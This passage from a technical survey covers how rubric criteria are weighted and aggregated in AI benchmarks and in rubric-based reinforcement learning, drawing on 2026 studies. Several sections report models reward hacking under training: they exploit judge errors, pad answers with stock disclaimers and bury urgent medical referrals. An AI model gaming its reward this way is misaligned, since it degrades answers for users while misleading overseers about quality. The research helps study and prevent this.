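critical weight = 0.15 / (0.15 + 0.20) = 0.43

X leads only while the weight on the critical criterion is below 0.43. The same calculation works with more than two criteria if the auditor varies that weight, keeps the other weights in proportion to each other, and replaces each system's easy score with its weighted average on the other criteria.

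The auditor can compare this swap point with the weights reasonable designers might choose. If experts propose weights between 0.3 and 0.6 for the critical criterion, they do not agree on whether X or Y is better, and the benchmark shouldn't present X as the clear winner. Sampling error also makes the swap point uncertain. If X's critical score comes from 100 test cases, its standard error is about 0.05. A true score of 0.45 would move the swap point to 0.50, and a true score of 0.35 would move it to 0.38.

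Finally, the auditor reports the critical scores separately. Nardo, Saisana and colleagues (2005) warn in the European Commission guide *Tools for Composite Indicators Building* that a composite can hide serious failings in some dimensions and make it harder to find the right remedy. In the example, a buyer who sees only the totals wouldn't know that X fails the critical dimension in 60% of cases. If the task requires a critical score of at least 0.90, all four systems are unacceptable and the swap point doesn't matter.

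These steps show what a ranking depends on, but they can't determine what should matter. Whether the critical dimension should have a weight above 0.43 depends on the harm a failure would cause, which the scores don't measure.

Some leaderboards let users choose their own weights, so they can see how the ranking depends on them. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (Allouah and Duchi, 2026) shows that this makes overfitting easier when developers keep submitting models to the same test set. More submissions can rank first under some weighting, so the feedback reveals more about the test set. The paper leaves open how often this happens in ordinary model development.

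### A benchmark dominated by its worst tasks

A scoring rule can also give too much influence to a system's failures. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Are Performance-Optimization Benchmarks Reliably Measuring Coding Agents?*, audited benchmarks in which AI agents edit real software to make it run faster. One of them, SWE-fficiency, has 498 tasks. Each task score is the agent's speed-up divided by the speed-up from an expert's patch, so 1 means that the agent matched the expert. The benchmark combines the task scores with a harmonic mean:

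score = 498 / (1/s₁ + 1/s₂ + … + 1/s₄₉₈)

where s is a task score, and anything below 0.001 counts as 0.001. Matching the expert adds 1 to the denominator. Beating the expert can reduce that by less than 1, whereas the lowest possible score increases it by 999. Very low scores can occur because the benchmark treats a failed patch as no edit. If the expert made the code 500 times faster, a failed patch scores 1/500.

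An agent that matches the expert on 497 tasks and gets 0.001 on the one remaining task has a total of 0.333. An agent that achieves only a third of the expert's speed-up on every task has the same total.

The audit measured each task's share of the denominator for eight submissions. The ten worst tasks accounted for 58.5% to 82.8% of the denominator, though they make up only 2% of the benchmark. For Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, a single task accounted for 33.6%. The score is therefore distorted towards the tasks a system finds hardest, the opposite of what happens when easy criteria dominate a sum.

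These are each submission's worst tasks, so they differ between agents and aren't necessarily the most important. Someone who adopts a harmonic mean to protect a critical criterion would also heavily penalise severe failures on trivial tasks.

Chen and colleagues then raised the minimum task score from 0.001 to 0.5, so that one failure could add at most 1 more to the denominator than a match would. Six of the eight submissions changed rank. Claude Opus 4.5, which had beaten the expert on 212 tasks, fell from first to third, behind Claude Opus 4.6 (258 tasks) and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 (259). The researchers don't recommend 0.5 as the minimum, and they accept that some users have good reason to penalise severe failures heavily.

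GSO, another benchmark in the audit, scores each submission by the percentage of tasks on which the agent at least matches the expert. GSO and SWE-fficiency ordered 9 of the 28 pairs of submissions differently. When Chen and colleagues applied the GSO rule to both sets of results, the number fell to 6. The scoring rule therefore explains some of the disagreement, and differences between the tasks presumably explain much of the rest.

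### Weights derived from the data

Some designers calculate weights from the scores instead of judging importance themselves. *Benchmark Health Index* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) rates 158 AI benchmarks on how well they separate models, how much room for improvement they leave and how widely their results are reported for capable models. It weights these three qualities with CRITIC, a method that gives a criterion more weight if its scores vary more and agree less with the scores on other criteria.

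The CRITIC weights were nearly equal, at 32.6% for separation, 35.7% for room for improvement and 31.6% for adoption. Zhu and colleagues found that CRITIC produced more stable rankings than equal weights when they added noise to the scores or left out some of the models. Removing one of the three qualities moved benchmarks by an average of 11 to 16 places in the ranking, and by as many as 82.

However, the variation in a criterion's scores does not measure its importance. If such a method were used on the fever rubric, with uncorrelated criteria and pass rates of 2% for the referral and 80% for each easy criterion, the weights would depend only on the standard deviations of the scores. These are 0.14 for the referral and 0.4 for each easy criterion, so the referral would get 8% of the weight instead of the designer's 33%. Its effective weight would fall from 11% to 0.4%, because the small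 standard deviation would reduce both its weight and its influence on the totals. If every system failed to refer the parent, the referral would get no weight.

Noise also increases variation. SWE-Perf, the third coding benchmark that Chen and colleagues audited, includes expert patches that barely change the running time. The median change was 0.03%, while repeated runs across four types of machine typically varied by 1.4 percentage points. A method based on spread can't separate such fluctuations from real differences between systems.

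Paruolo and colleagues make a similar objection to principal component analysis, which chooses weights that maximise or minimise the variance of the index. Such weights don't reflect the value judgements behind an index and are hard to explain to its users. *The Use of Information Entropy and Expert Opinion* proposes a compromise in which experts set minimum and maximum weights for each variable, and an optimisation finds the weights within those limits that best separate the cases. For a critical criterion, the minimum would matter more than the maximum, because it would still apply if every system got the same score on it.

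### When several criteria give a coherent ranking

Under the pairwise rules that Munda and Nardo recommend, each criterion ranks the systems as a voter would. Zhang and Hardt (2024) likewise treated tasks as voters when they applied Arrow's theorem, a result from voting theory, to multi-task benchmarks. The theorem shows that no rule for combining several rankings of three or more options can always produce a coherent ranking, follow unanimous preferences, avoid giving one voter all the power, and make the order of any two options depend only on how the voters rank those two. Zhang and Hardt described a trade-off between the diversity of a benchmark's tasks and the stability of its ranking.

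In *Beyond Arrow*, Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026) ask when these problems disappear. They used results for 23 language models of the GPT-4 generation on the 57 subjects of MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test. On formal logic, GPT-4 beat Qwen1.5 on two of three measures (accuracy, speed and brevity), Qwen1.5 beat GPT-3.5 on two, and GPT-3.5 beat GPT-4 on two, so majority voting gave no overall winner. Averaging the models' ranks avoids such cycles but makes the order of two models depend on which others are included. On world history, adding the weaker Llama-2 moved GPT-3.5 from behind Claude 3 Opus to ahead of it.

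A weighted sum on fixed scales has neither problem, but local scales bring the instability back. Suppose a benchmark puts the four systems in the audit example on local scales, with the worst at 0 and the best at 1 on each dimension, and weights the two dimensions equally. Y beats X by 0.81 to 0.50. The benchmark then adds a fifth system that always fails the critical dimension, scoring 0, and scores 0.70 on the easy one. The critical scale now starts at 0, which raises X's rescaled critical score from 0 to 0.67. X, which often fails the critical dimension, moves into first place, ahead of Y by 0.83 to 0.81.

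Gordienko and colleagues identify three conditions under which majority voting gives a coherent ranking that doesn't depend on irrelevant models. The first two guarantee this when the number of measures is odd.

- The models can stand in a line, for example by size, so that each measure favours one point on the line and likes models less the further they are from it.
- In any set of models, every measure separates some group from the rest, ranking the whole group either above or below them.
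- Any two measures disagree on the order of at most one pair of models.

The study tested 3,486 combinations of models and measures. In 46.5% of them, at least one condition held for all 57 subjects. The conditions are sufficient but not necessary for majority voting to give a coherent ranking, and it gave one in 93.7% of the individual cases, compared with 66.6% for random rankings. It always did so with three measures of accuracy, and in 80.8% of cases with one measure of accuracy and two of efficiency.

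Measures cohere most easily when they are almost the same. The accuracy measures differ only in how strictly they match a model's answer to the correct one, so they usually produce the same ranking. Three such measures would outweigh a single safety measure whenever they agreed.

### Overlapping benchmarks

The same problem arises when an overall ranking combines whole benchmarks, because a popular subject may have many similar tests. Lin and Lin (2026), in *Balance of Benchmarks*, collected developers' reported scores for 354 model configurations on 148 benchmarks. They added four exact copies of one benchmark and measured how far the models moved in the ranking, repeating this for eight different benchmarks.

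With a plain average of standardised scores, models moved by 5.9 places on average. Lin and Lin reduced this to 1.9 places by fitting a curve to each benchmark that places easy and hard tests on a common scale of ability. They reduced it further, to 0.6 places, by giving less weight to benchmarks with similar descriptions. A language model converts each description into a list of numbers, and a formula turns the distance between two descriptions into a similarity from 0 to 1. Each benchmark's weight is proportional to

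1 / (sum of its similarities to all the benchmarks, including itself)

Before rescaling, an isolated benchmark gets a weight of 1. If five benchmarks are exact copies of each other, each gets 1/5, so together they count as much as one isolated benchmark.

This can backfire when developers report only some of the results. If a model has a score for the original but none of the copies, that subject gets only a fifth of its intended weight. When each copy was reported a quarter of the time, models moved by 0.76 places on average, compared with 0.68 when all benchmarks had equal weight. Lin and Lin then calculated the weights separately for each model, using only the benchmarks reported for it, and the average movement fell to 0.15 places.

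The adjustment made rankings more stable, but not clearly more accurate. Adjusted and equal weights were about equally good at predicting how models would rank on benchmarks that Lin and Lin had withheld. Two tests with similar descriptions may measure different abilities, and the rule doesn't account for how important a subject is. Ten safety benchmarks with nearly identical descriptions would together get about as much weight as one benchmark on an isolated subject, so a designer who considers safety critical would still have to set the group's weight.

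## Training experiments that separate the weights from the sum

An audit compares finished systems, whereas a model in training adapts its answers to the score. If the answers get worse while the score rises, the cause may be the weights, mistakes by the judge, something important missing from the rubric, or the use of a sum of separate verdicts at all. Experiments published in 2026 tried to tell these causes apart.

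### Errors by the judge

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on medical and science questions. They took the rubrics from RubricHub, a large, automatically generated collection. In each subject, they trained one copy with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and another with the more accurate GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of three stronger models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) then graded the answers on the same rubrics, so any gap between the panel's scores and the training judge's came from the judging alone.

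On answers from the untrained model, GPT-OSS-120B agreed with the panel's majority on 92% of verdicts in both subjects, while GPT-4o-mini agreed on 83% in medicine and 76% in science. Every 25 training steps, the researchers looked at the criteria that the training judge had just begun to pass and calculated what share of their total weight came from criteria the whole panel rejected. With GPT-4o-mini as the training judge, this share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With GPT-OSS-120B, it stayed between 15% and 28% and showed no upward trend.

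The judge's most common error, a third of the 53,447 cases, was to pass a criterion with two requirements when the answer met only one. A model can then earn the full weight of a demanding criterion by doing the easier part. Raising the weight wouldn't help, because the judge would still award it in full to answers that met only one requirement.

### What the rubric left out

A better judge did not solve the whole problem. Mahmoud and colleagues compared the medical model trained with GPT-OSS-120B with the original model on 500 questions. The panel of three models preferred the trained model on 85.8% of questions when it used the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4% when it compared the answers without the rubric. On a scale of 1 to 7, the panel rated the trained model higher for completeness (5.63 against 4.56) but lower for factual correctness (4.00 against 4.85), conciseness (2.80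 against 5.71) and overall quality (3.89 against 4.91).

Items that require something to be present, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a style of formatting, made up 90.2% of the rubrics' weight. Items that check accuracy or rule something out made up 8.6%. During training, the pass rate rose from 27.6% to 42.5% on the presence items and fell from 51.6% to 49.6% on the accuracy and exclusion items.

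Among the presence items, those that take little effort to satisfy improved most. The pass rate for safety disclaimers rose from 25.6% to 60.4%, and for mentions of a topic from 35.0% to 58.4%. Specific factual statements, which held half the weight, rose only from 21.1% to 33.7%. Disclaimers counted as hard criteria for the untrained model because their pass rate was low, but a stock sentence could satisfy many of them. A low pass rate before training therefore doesn't always mean that a criterion is hard to learn.

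Mahmoud and colleagues stress that the link between these rubrics and the worse answers is correlational. Answers grew from about 2,100 to 5,800 characters. When a model's answer to a given question met more presence items, it also tended to contain more false claims, though false claims did not make up a larger share of its claims. None of the runs changed the balance of the rubric, and they trained each configuration only once.

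The judges without the rubric were not neutral either, because they had instructions to count false claims and to rate a long list with several errors below a shorter, accurate answer. Their preference for the original model partly reflects those instructions.

On HealthBench questions, the same trained model lost only 0.24 points of overall quality. Mahmoud and colleagues link this smaller decline to HealthBench's rubrics, which give 22.5% of their weight to accuracy and prohibitions. But the model had trained on RubricHub in both cases, and the judges never saw the HealthBench rubrics, so the balance of those rubrics can't explain why the judges found a smaller decline.

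### Higher coverage, less appropriate answers

Mahmoud and colleagues proposed reweighting the criteria and adding penalties as next steps. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* tests both, along with several replacements for the sum. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B on RubricHub's medical questions, three times for each main method, and used DeepSeek-V4-Pro to judge the results on coverage and appropriateness. Coverage is the HealthBench score on the criteria specific to each conversation. Appropriateness is the score on HealthBench's consensus criteria, which physicians wrote and which were not used in training. These include, for instance, whether an answer states an emergency referral clearly or buries it in text.

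Training on the weighted sum raised coverage from 26.6 to 32.1 and lowered appropriateness from 54.1 to 26.0. In repeat runs that tracked progress, most of the drop in appropriateness occurred in the first 50 of 300 steps. With the larger Qwen3-8B, appropriateness fell from 62.5 to 29.5.

In reply to "My baby has a fever", the trained model wrote 10,890 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria. In another case, it wrote 2,165 characters before telling the user to call 911. Judges that saw no rubric also preferred the untrained model's medical answers. DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred them in 66% of decided comparisons and GPT-5.6-luna in 94%.

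### What the reward pays for before training

The researchers then edited the untrained model's answers to 300 clinical questions and measured how much each edit changed the reward, in points out of 100. They compared the weighted sum with two alternatives. In the grouped version, the criteria keep their wording, but a group's weight counts only if the answer meets every criterion in the group. ProRubric, the paper's proposed method, also rewrites each group as a short description and adds conditions under which the group fails.

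| Edit to the answer | Weighted sum | Grouped | ProRubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name a rubric item without analysing it | +7.3 | −0.3 | +2.2 |
| Name only the topic | −0.4 | +0.6 | −3.8 |
| Recommend a needless high-risk test | +0.3 | −1.4 | −5.8 |
| Delete the key advice | −0.9 | −0.8 | −2.2 |
| Paraphrase the answer | +1.1 | +1.1 | +1.0 |

A paraphrase should not change the reward, so changes of about one point mean little. Under the weighted sum, an answer that leaves out the key advice but names one extra item would score about 6 points higher.

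Grouping removed the reward for naming an item but hardly increased the penalty for deleting the key advice. One likely reason is that many answers already failed another criterion in the same group, so deleting the advice lost them no further reward. The grouped reward protects critical advice only in answers that are otherwise close to completing the group.

### The same criteria under different rules

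The table shows results for Qwen3-4B trained with different rewards. The "pull" in the last three rows is a KL penalty, which discourages the model from drifting away from its original behaviour.

| Training reward | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Weighted sum, new weights | 25.3 | 32.0 |
| Weighted sum, shorter answers | 27.1 | 30.4 |
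| Same criteria, grouped | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| Same criteria, one holistic score | 36.7 | 34.9 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 |
| Weighted sum, added criterion on appropriateness | 34.2 | 33.7 |
| ProRubric, same added criterion | 43.1 | 35.3 |
| Weighted sum, strong pull | 49.3 | 28.4 |
| ProRubric, mild pull | 48.0 | 30.5 |
| ProRubric, strong pull | 53.6 | 28.4 |

Reweighting made no useful difference, but the researchers tested only one set of new weights. They tripled the weight of the criteria tagged as critical (13.5% of all criteria) and gave no weight to formatting items and duplicates (18.5%). They also gave a weight of −1 to criteria about needless tests (2.6%).

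In a rubric with 30 criteria of equal original weight, about four would be critical. After the change, those four would hold 38% of the positive weight, or roughly 9% each, and any four ordinary criteria could still outweigh one of them. To keep all the ordinary criteria together from outweighing one critical criterion, its weight would have to be about 20 times that of an ordinary one, not 3 times. The experiment shows that a moderate correction failed, but it doesn't show what a much larger one would do.

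Lowering the length limit also made little difference to appropriateness, though it shortened the answers by 42%, to 6,800 characters. ProRubric's answers were more appropriate despite being longer, at 9,800 characters. When both models had the same limit of 2,048 tokens, ProRubric won 83% of decided comparisons in medicine, so its advantage over the sum doesn't come from brevity.

### How grouping changes the incentive

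The grouped score has the same form as the additive score, with groups in place of criteria:

score = (W₁g₁ + … + W_K g_K) / (W₁ + … + W_K)

Here W is the sum of the absolute weights of the criteria in a group, and K is the number of groups. The verdict g is 1 if the answer meets every positive criterion in the group and avoids everything its penalty criteria describe, and 0 otherwise.

Under a plain sum, a small rise in a criterion's pass rate increases the expected score by that rise times the criterion's weight, regardless of the other criteria's pass rates. Under grouping, if the verdicts are independent, the increase is the rise times the whole group's weight times the pass rates of the other criteria in the group. Suppose a group has three criteria, each with weight 5, with pass rates of 90%, 90% and 10%. Raising the hard criterion's pass rate by one percentage point adds 15 × 0.9 ×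 0.9 × 0.01 ≈ 0.12 points, while the same rise for an easy criterion adds about 0.01. The plain sum would add 0.05 in either case, so grouping shifts the incentive towards the hard criterion without changing the weights.

The advantage disappears when a group contains several hard criteria. If the pass rates were 90%, 10% and 10%, improving a hard criterion by one point would add 0.01. The researchers also tried putting the whole rubric into one group. Appropriateness was 36.9, but coverage fell to 33.5. About two thirds of the sets of sampled answers had identical rewards, so the model learned nothing from them.

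Scores also depend on how the criteria are grouped. Suppose the fever rubric puts the referral and temperature-taking in one group and the remaining three criteria in another. Answer A, which omits the referral, drops from 67% to 50%, and answer B stays at 50%. If calm language moves into the referral's group, B fails both groups and scores 0%, while A still earns 33% for fluids and causes.

ProRubric has a language model sort the criteria into two to five groups before training. Each group's description ends with a failure clause, a condition that voids the group whatever else the answer contains. In the car accident rubric, the group on recognising the emergency fails if the answer presents the situation as non-urgent. Removing the failure clauses lowered appropriateness by 2.3 points, which is within the variation between runs.

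Groups inherit the weights of their members, so grouping doesn't correct an imbalance between subjects. An answer to the car accident question that fails the emergency group and passes everything else still gets 75%.

### One judgement or many

The holistic score is simpler than ProRubric and did about as well. The judge reads the unchanged checklist and gives the whole answer a mark from 1 to 10, a method that Gunjal and colleagues call implicit aggregation. With Qwen3-8B, it scored 47.6 on appropriateness, compared with 45.8 for ProRubric and 29.5 for the sum.

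Blending criteria, which Rao and Callison-Burch try to prevent, may have been useful in these experiments, because a judge who considers the whole answer can notice when twenty pieces of correct advice obscure the one that matters. However, nobody can then tell which criterion lowered the mark.

An all-or-nothing rule doesn't seem essential. A version of ProRubric that gave each group partial credit on a four-level scale scored 36.3, about the same as the all-or-nothing version. In none of the successful replacements does the judge score each criterion alone and add up the verdicts.

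### Missing penalties or additive scoring

Mahmoud and colleagues attribute the gap that remains under a good judge to rubrics that don't penalise important failures. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* attributes most of the damage in medicine to the sum. Its grouped version is the clearest evidence, because it raises appropriateness by 8.9 points without changing the wording of the criteria. The holistic score is weaker evidence, since the judge may also mark an answer down for faults that aren't on the checklist.

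But the paper's results support the other explanation almost as strongly. Adding one criterion to the ordinary sum, that the answer should address the question, stay in scope and suit the person, raised appropriateness by 8.2 points. Adding the same criterion to ProRubric raised appropriateness by 6.3 points. Changing the rule and filling the gap in the rubric both help, and neither makes the other redundant.

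The added criterion also had a large weight, equal to the original total divided by the number of ProRubric groups, or between a sixth and a third of the new total. A typical critical criterion in the reweighting experiment had a far smaller share, and none of the existing criteria forbade burying the key advice. So weights can make a difference within a sum if a criterion describes the fault and has a large enough share of the total.

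The gain may overstate the benefit, because the added criterion is nearly the same as the physicians' criteria used to measure success. The added criterion also worked mainly by discouraging padding. The training judge failed 54.0% of the untrained model's answers on this criterion. Inserting extra rubric terms raised the failure rate to 81.7%, while deleting the key sentence raised it only to 57.1%.

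Judge error probably contributes as well. Appropriateness fell by 8.2 points when scored by a judge from the same family as the training judge, compared with 28.1 points when scored by DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Before training, this judge gave a pass where DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave a fail in 27.5% of all verdicts on the physicians' criteria. After training, the figure was 44–46%. The model may have learned partly to satisfy one family of judges, as in Mahmoud and colleagues' experiments.

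No model trained on a rubric reward matched the untrained model's appropriateness while still learning much. Under the strong pull, ProRubric came within half a point of it, but coverage rose by only 1.8 points. Under the mild pull, ProRubric gained 3.9 points of coverage and lost 6.1 points of appropriateness, a much better trade-off than with the plain sum. ProRubric still adds up its groups, so extra material still raises the reward.

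Supervised fine-tuning did better on both measures. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B to imitate RubricHub answers, each chosen for having the best rubric score among six samples. Appropriateness rose to 66.3, and coverage was about 35. Using an imperfect score to choose good answers evidently does less harm than training a model for hundreds of steps to maximise that score. However, fine-tuning also lowered results on some tests outside its subject. Qwen3-8B, for example, dropped 12 points on a set of graduate-level science questions.

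### Science, dialogue and writing

To compare results across subjects, the researchers scored answers on four general criteria: whether they put the main request first, suit the user's circumstances, leave out needless material and separate supported claims from uncertain ones. Training on the weighted sum lowered this score by 28.9 points in medicine, 11.2 in science and 7.1 in dialogue, but raised it by 16.0 in writing.

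Science rubrics are harder to satisfy with a passing mention, since a criterion may ask for something like the derivation of a threshold energy. Naming an item left the reward unchanged in 195 of 300 science answers, but adding correct, unrequested material raised it by 10.8 points on average. The model could therefore earn more by writing real but unnecessary explanations. Grouping or holistic scoring recovered at most 3.2 points of appropriateness, while ProRubric recovered 7.5. The researchers conclude that, in science, rewriting the criteria matters as well as changing the rule that combines them.

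Judges disagree on whether the trained science answers are worse. Without a rubric, DeepSeek-V4-Pro rated them better in 262 of 300 comparisons because it judged the extra completeness worth the length. GPT-5.6-luna rated the untrained model's answers better in 90% of decided comparisons.

The rise in writing has no established explanation. The four subjects also have different rubrics, with 7.5 criteria per question in science and 27 to 32 in the others, so the experiment can't separate the effect of subject from the effect of rubric. Discouraging additions is a disadvantage when users want an exhaustive list. On a test of research questions, ProRubric scored 61.1, below the weighted sum's 62.9.

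### Credit without its prerequisite

Some criteria make sense only if an answer meets another criterion. *Mitigating False Credit Propagation* (Lv, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes how a plain sum ignores this. Such a sum can reward an answer for its use of evidence even if the facts are wrong, or penalise an answer for lacking a medical disclaimer even if it gives no medical advice.

Their method, GEAR, has a language model map these dependencies before training. During training, it reduces a criterion's verdict when the prerequisite is doubtful:

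adjusted verdict = verdict × [P + (1 − P)r]

P is the estimated probability that the answer meets the prerequisite, and r is the share of credit that remains if it doesn't. The researchers set r to 0.6 for weak prerequisites, 0.2 for strong ones and 0 for criteria that apply only under a certain condition. A criterion with several prerequisites has one bracket for each.

Suppose the fever rubric also gave 5 points for explaining what to take to hospital, with the referral as a strong prerequisite. The judge is 90% confident that an answer explains this but 10% confident that it tells the parent to go there. The adjusted verdict is 0.9 × (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.2) = 0.25, so the explanation earns 1.3 points instead of 4.5. GEAR then adds the adjusted verdicts as usual. Advice on fluids doesn't depend on the referral, so answer A would keep its points for that advice and still beat B.

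Lv and colleagues trained two small models on medical, writing and legal tasks. The average score was 66.5 with the plain sum and 73.3 with GEAR. Writing the prerequisites into the criteria and keeping the plain sum gave 70.2, so better wording alone achieved more than half of the gain. Withholding all credit whenever a prerequisite failed gave about 64, worse than the plain sum. The researchers attribute this to the abrupt cut-off, which denies an answer credit it deserved when the judge wrongly marks a prerequisite as failed.

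These are ordinary rubric scores, so they don't show whether the critical criteria improved, but they show that a plain sum may not be the best training reward even when the goal is a higher plain sum on new questions. ProRubric's higher coverage in the medical experiments also supports this. People who compared 250 pairs of answers chose GEAR's in 73% of the untied cases, but they judged how well the answers fitted the rubric, not whether the facts were right.

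### Removing criteria at random

*Rubric Dropout* keeps the weights and the sum but removes a random share of the criteria from the reward at each training step. The same reduced rubric applies to all answers to a question. This is meant to keep the model from relying on a trick, such as opening every answer with a bulleted summary, because the criterion that rewards the trick is repeatedly removed.

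On average, every criterion loses the same proportion of its influence, so the relative weights stay the same. Any benefit must come from the added randomness. If f is the share of criteria removed, the variance this adds to an answer's lead over its group, before GRPO rescales it, is roughly

f(1 − f)(w₁²d₁² + … + wₖ²dₖ²)

where d is the verdict on the answer minus the group's average verdict. A lead of 10 points from one criterion gives a sum of 100 in the brackets, while ten leads of 1 point give a sum of 10. Dropout thus makes the signal noisiest when an answer's advantage depends on a single criterion. The researchers offer this only as an intuition for why tricks spread more slowly. It would apply equally to a rare answer that is ahead because it alone contains the referral.

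Qwen3-8B was trained with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 checked its answers on separate benchmarks. Without dropout, the score Claude gave in medicine peaked at 31.2% and averaged 28.2% late in training. Dropping about half the criteria raised the late average to 30.1% in medicine and from 50.4% to 57.4% in science. Dropping 60% in medicine gave a slightly worse result than dropping none. Reweighting towards the criteria that best separated the answers also did worse, at 27.0%.

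Dropout mostly slowed the decline after the peak. Stopping training at the peak would have helped more, since the best science score without dropout was 67.5%, well above the late average with dropout. Finding the peak requires regular checks by a better judge, which costs about 20 times as much per token as the training judge.

The criteria that benefited were often demanding. At the end of the medical runs, the pass rate for taking the user's context into account was 44.0% with half the criteria removed and 31.3% with none removed, while communication criteria hardly changed. Dropping similar criteria together, so that no near-copy remained to reward the same trick, raised the averages late in training by another 0.8 to 2.8 points. Almost every result comes from a single run.

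Another drawback of random removal is that it can drop critical criteria. If the reduced fever rubric omits the referral, answer A beats B by 15 points instead of 5, and that training step pushes the model harder towards leaving the referral out. The researchers suggest exempting critical criteria from removal but did not test this.

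## Training experiments with adaptive weights and gates

The medical experiment that tripled the weight of critical criteria kept its weights fixed throughout training. Pass rates change as the model learns, so a criterion that distinguishes between answers at the start may be saturated a hundred steps later. Some methods published in 2026 therefore adjust the weights during training. Others withhold the reward when an answer fails an essential criterion, or help the model produce answers it rarely writes on its own.

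### Focal Reward step by step

*Focal Reward* (Huang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gives more weight to criteria that even the model's better answers fail to satisfy. The judge reads the answers to a question two at a time and scores each from 0 to 10 on every criterion. On "hard rules", such as format constraints and explicit instructions, an answer can score only 0 or 10.

1. It compares the answers using the base weights. In each pair, the answer with the higher weighted score gains 1 point, or 2 if it leads by at least 1, and the other answer loses as many.
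2. It estimates how saturated each criterion is. The saturation P is the average score on the criterion divided by 10, with better answers counting more. An answer with R points counts in proportion to e^(R/10), so in a group of eight the best answer can count up to 16 times as much as the worst.
3. It multiplies each base weight by (1 − P)², the square of the remaining headroom, and rescales the weights to their original total. A small constant keeps any weight from reaching zero.
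4. It repeats the comparisons with the new weights and uses the resulting points as the reward.

Suppose two answers to the parent of the feverish baby are scored on urgency and helpful detail, each with a base weight of 0.5.

| | Urgency | Detail | Score with base weights | Score with new weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer 1 | 5 | 10 | 7.5 | 5.5 |
| Answer 2 | 7 | 7 | 7.0 | 7.0 |

Answer 1 wins the first comparison by 0.5, so it gets +1 and answer 2 gets −1. Answer 1 therefore counts for 55% of the averages and answer 2 for 45%. The saturation is 0.59 for urgency and 0.86 for detail, which leaves headroom of 0.41 and 0.14. Squaring and rescaling the headroom gives urgency 90% of the weight. Answer 2, the more urgent answer, now wins by 1.5, so training favours it.

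### Results for Focal Reward

Huang and colleagues trained three Qwen models on 10,000 general questions and, in separate runs, on 10,000 science questions, with eight answers per question. They compared Focal Reward with equal weights, weights chosen by GPT-4o, a veto that gates the score on the hard rules, and a reward based on the lowest criterion score. The table shows averages over six benchmarks.

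| Training reward | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-30B-A3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 33.8 | 50.0 | 54.4 |
| Veto | 40.2 | 53.7 | 61.4 |
| Minimum score | 40.6 | 54.0 | 61.3 |
| Equal weights | 43.5 | 58.0 | 65.5 |
| GPT-4o's weights | 43.3 | 58.6 | 66.4 |
| Focal Reward, from equal weights | 45.7 | 60.0 | 67.9 |
| Focal Reward, from GPT-4o's weights | 45.3 | 60.0 | 68.9 |

The better version of Focal Reward beat the better set of fixed weights in all 18 combinations of model and benchmark. The choice of base weights made little difference, because both versions ended up with similar weights.

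The researchers also sorted the training criteria by the untrained model's scores, calling those below 5 hard and those above 8.5 easy. For Qwen3-8B on general questions, the pass rate on hard criteria was 35.9% with fixed weights and 42.6% with Focal Reward. On easy criteria, it was 87.9% with fixed weights and 87.6% with Focal Reward. Across the three models and two subjects, Focal Reward raised the hard pass rate by 5 to 10 percentage points and changed the easy pass rate by less than 1 point. Qwen3-8B's general answers were 26% shorter than with fixed weights, but 2.7 times as long as the untrained model's.

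These pass rates appear to come from the training judge, so part of the gain may come from answers that exploit the judge's errors. The benchmark results don't have this weakness, but they measure overall quality, not how often answers fail a critical criterion. The researchers also didn't repeat the training runs to measure how much results vary by chance.

Two further runs with Qwen2.5-7B tested which parts of the method matter. On the four general benchmarks, Focal Reward averaged 48.6 and equal weights 46.1. When all answers counted equally in the saturation estimate, the average fell to 46.7. When the program calculated the new weights once and then kept them fixed, the average fell to 46.0, so the adjusted weights were no better than equal ones unless they kept changing.

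The paper also offers a proof that weights of this form are best at a given moment. But the proof assumes that a criterion's useful signal is proportional to its base weight times a power of its headroom, which is nearly the same as assuming the conclusion. The experiments are therefore better evidence for the method.

### Difficulty is not importance

Headroom measures how often answers fall short on a criterion, not how much the failure matters. Models may fail a criterion because it is critical and hard, because it is trivial but awkward to meet, because it contradicts another requirement, or because the judge rejects good answers. Focal Reward raises the criterion's weight in all four cases.

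It also lowers the weight of critical criteria that most answers meet. Suppose seven of eight answers obey a ban on recommending aspirin for the baby, while only one is exactly 150 words long. If all the answers count equally, the headroom is 1/8 for the ban and 7/8 for the word count. Squaring the headroom reduces the ban's weight by a factor of 49 relative to the word count's. The answer that recommends aspirin then loses very little, and could even win if it has the right length. Many safety rules are like this ban, because models usually obey them and a single violation is serious.

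Two of the paper's examples show the benefit and the risk of adaptive weights. In the first, a user asked the model to pretend to be a man living in the UK. The model trained with fixed weights wrote a biography in the third person, neglecting the first-person criterion, which was clearly the main request. Focal Reward raised that criterion's weight from 37.5% to 78.2%, and the resulting model played the role correctly.

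In the second example, a user said they were trying to write a story about a researcher who unleashes an ancient curse. Focal Reward raised the weight of a criterion for suggesting how to develop the story from 11.1% to 72.5%. The researchers consider such suggestions the user's main need, but the user had not asked for them. The criterion requiring the story to contain the researcher and the curse was fully saturated, so it kept almost no weight, which does no harm as long as every answer meets it.

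The estimate also depends on how generously the judge scores. If the judge added 2 points to both urgency scores in the worked example, the difference between the answers would stay the same, but the new weight of urgency would be 71% instead of 90%. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that a poorly calibrated judge can distort the weights and that adaptive weighting may amplify flaws in a rubric.

### Adapting weights within severity classes

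*MetaRubric* (Fan and Yoon, 2026) limits how far difficulty can override importance. It sorts criteria into four classes with base weights of 4 (nice to have), 5 (should have), 6 (must have) and 8 (contraindication, something the answer must avoid). Within each class, it groups criteria by how the requirement changes when one fact in the question changes, such as the patient's age.

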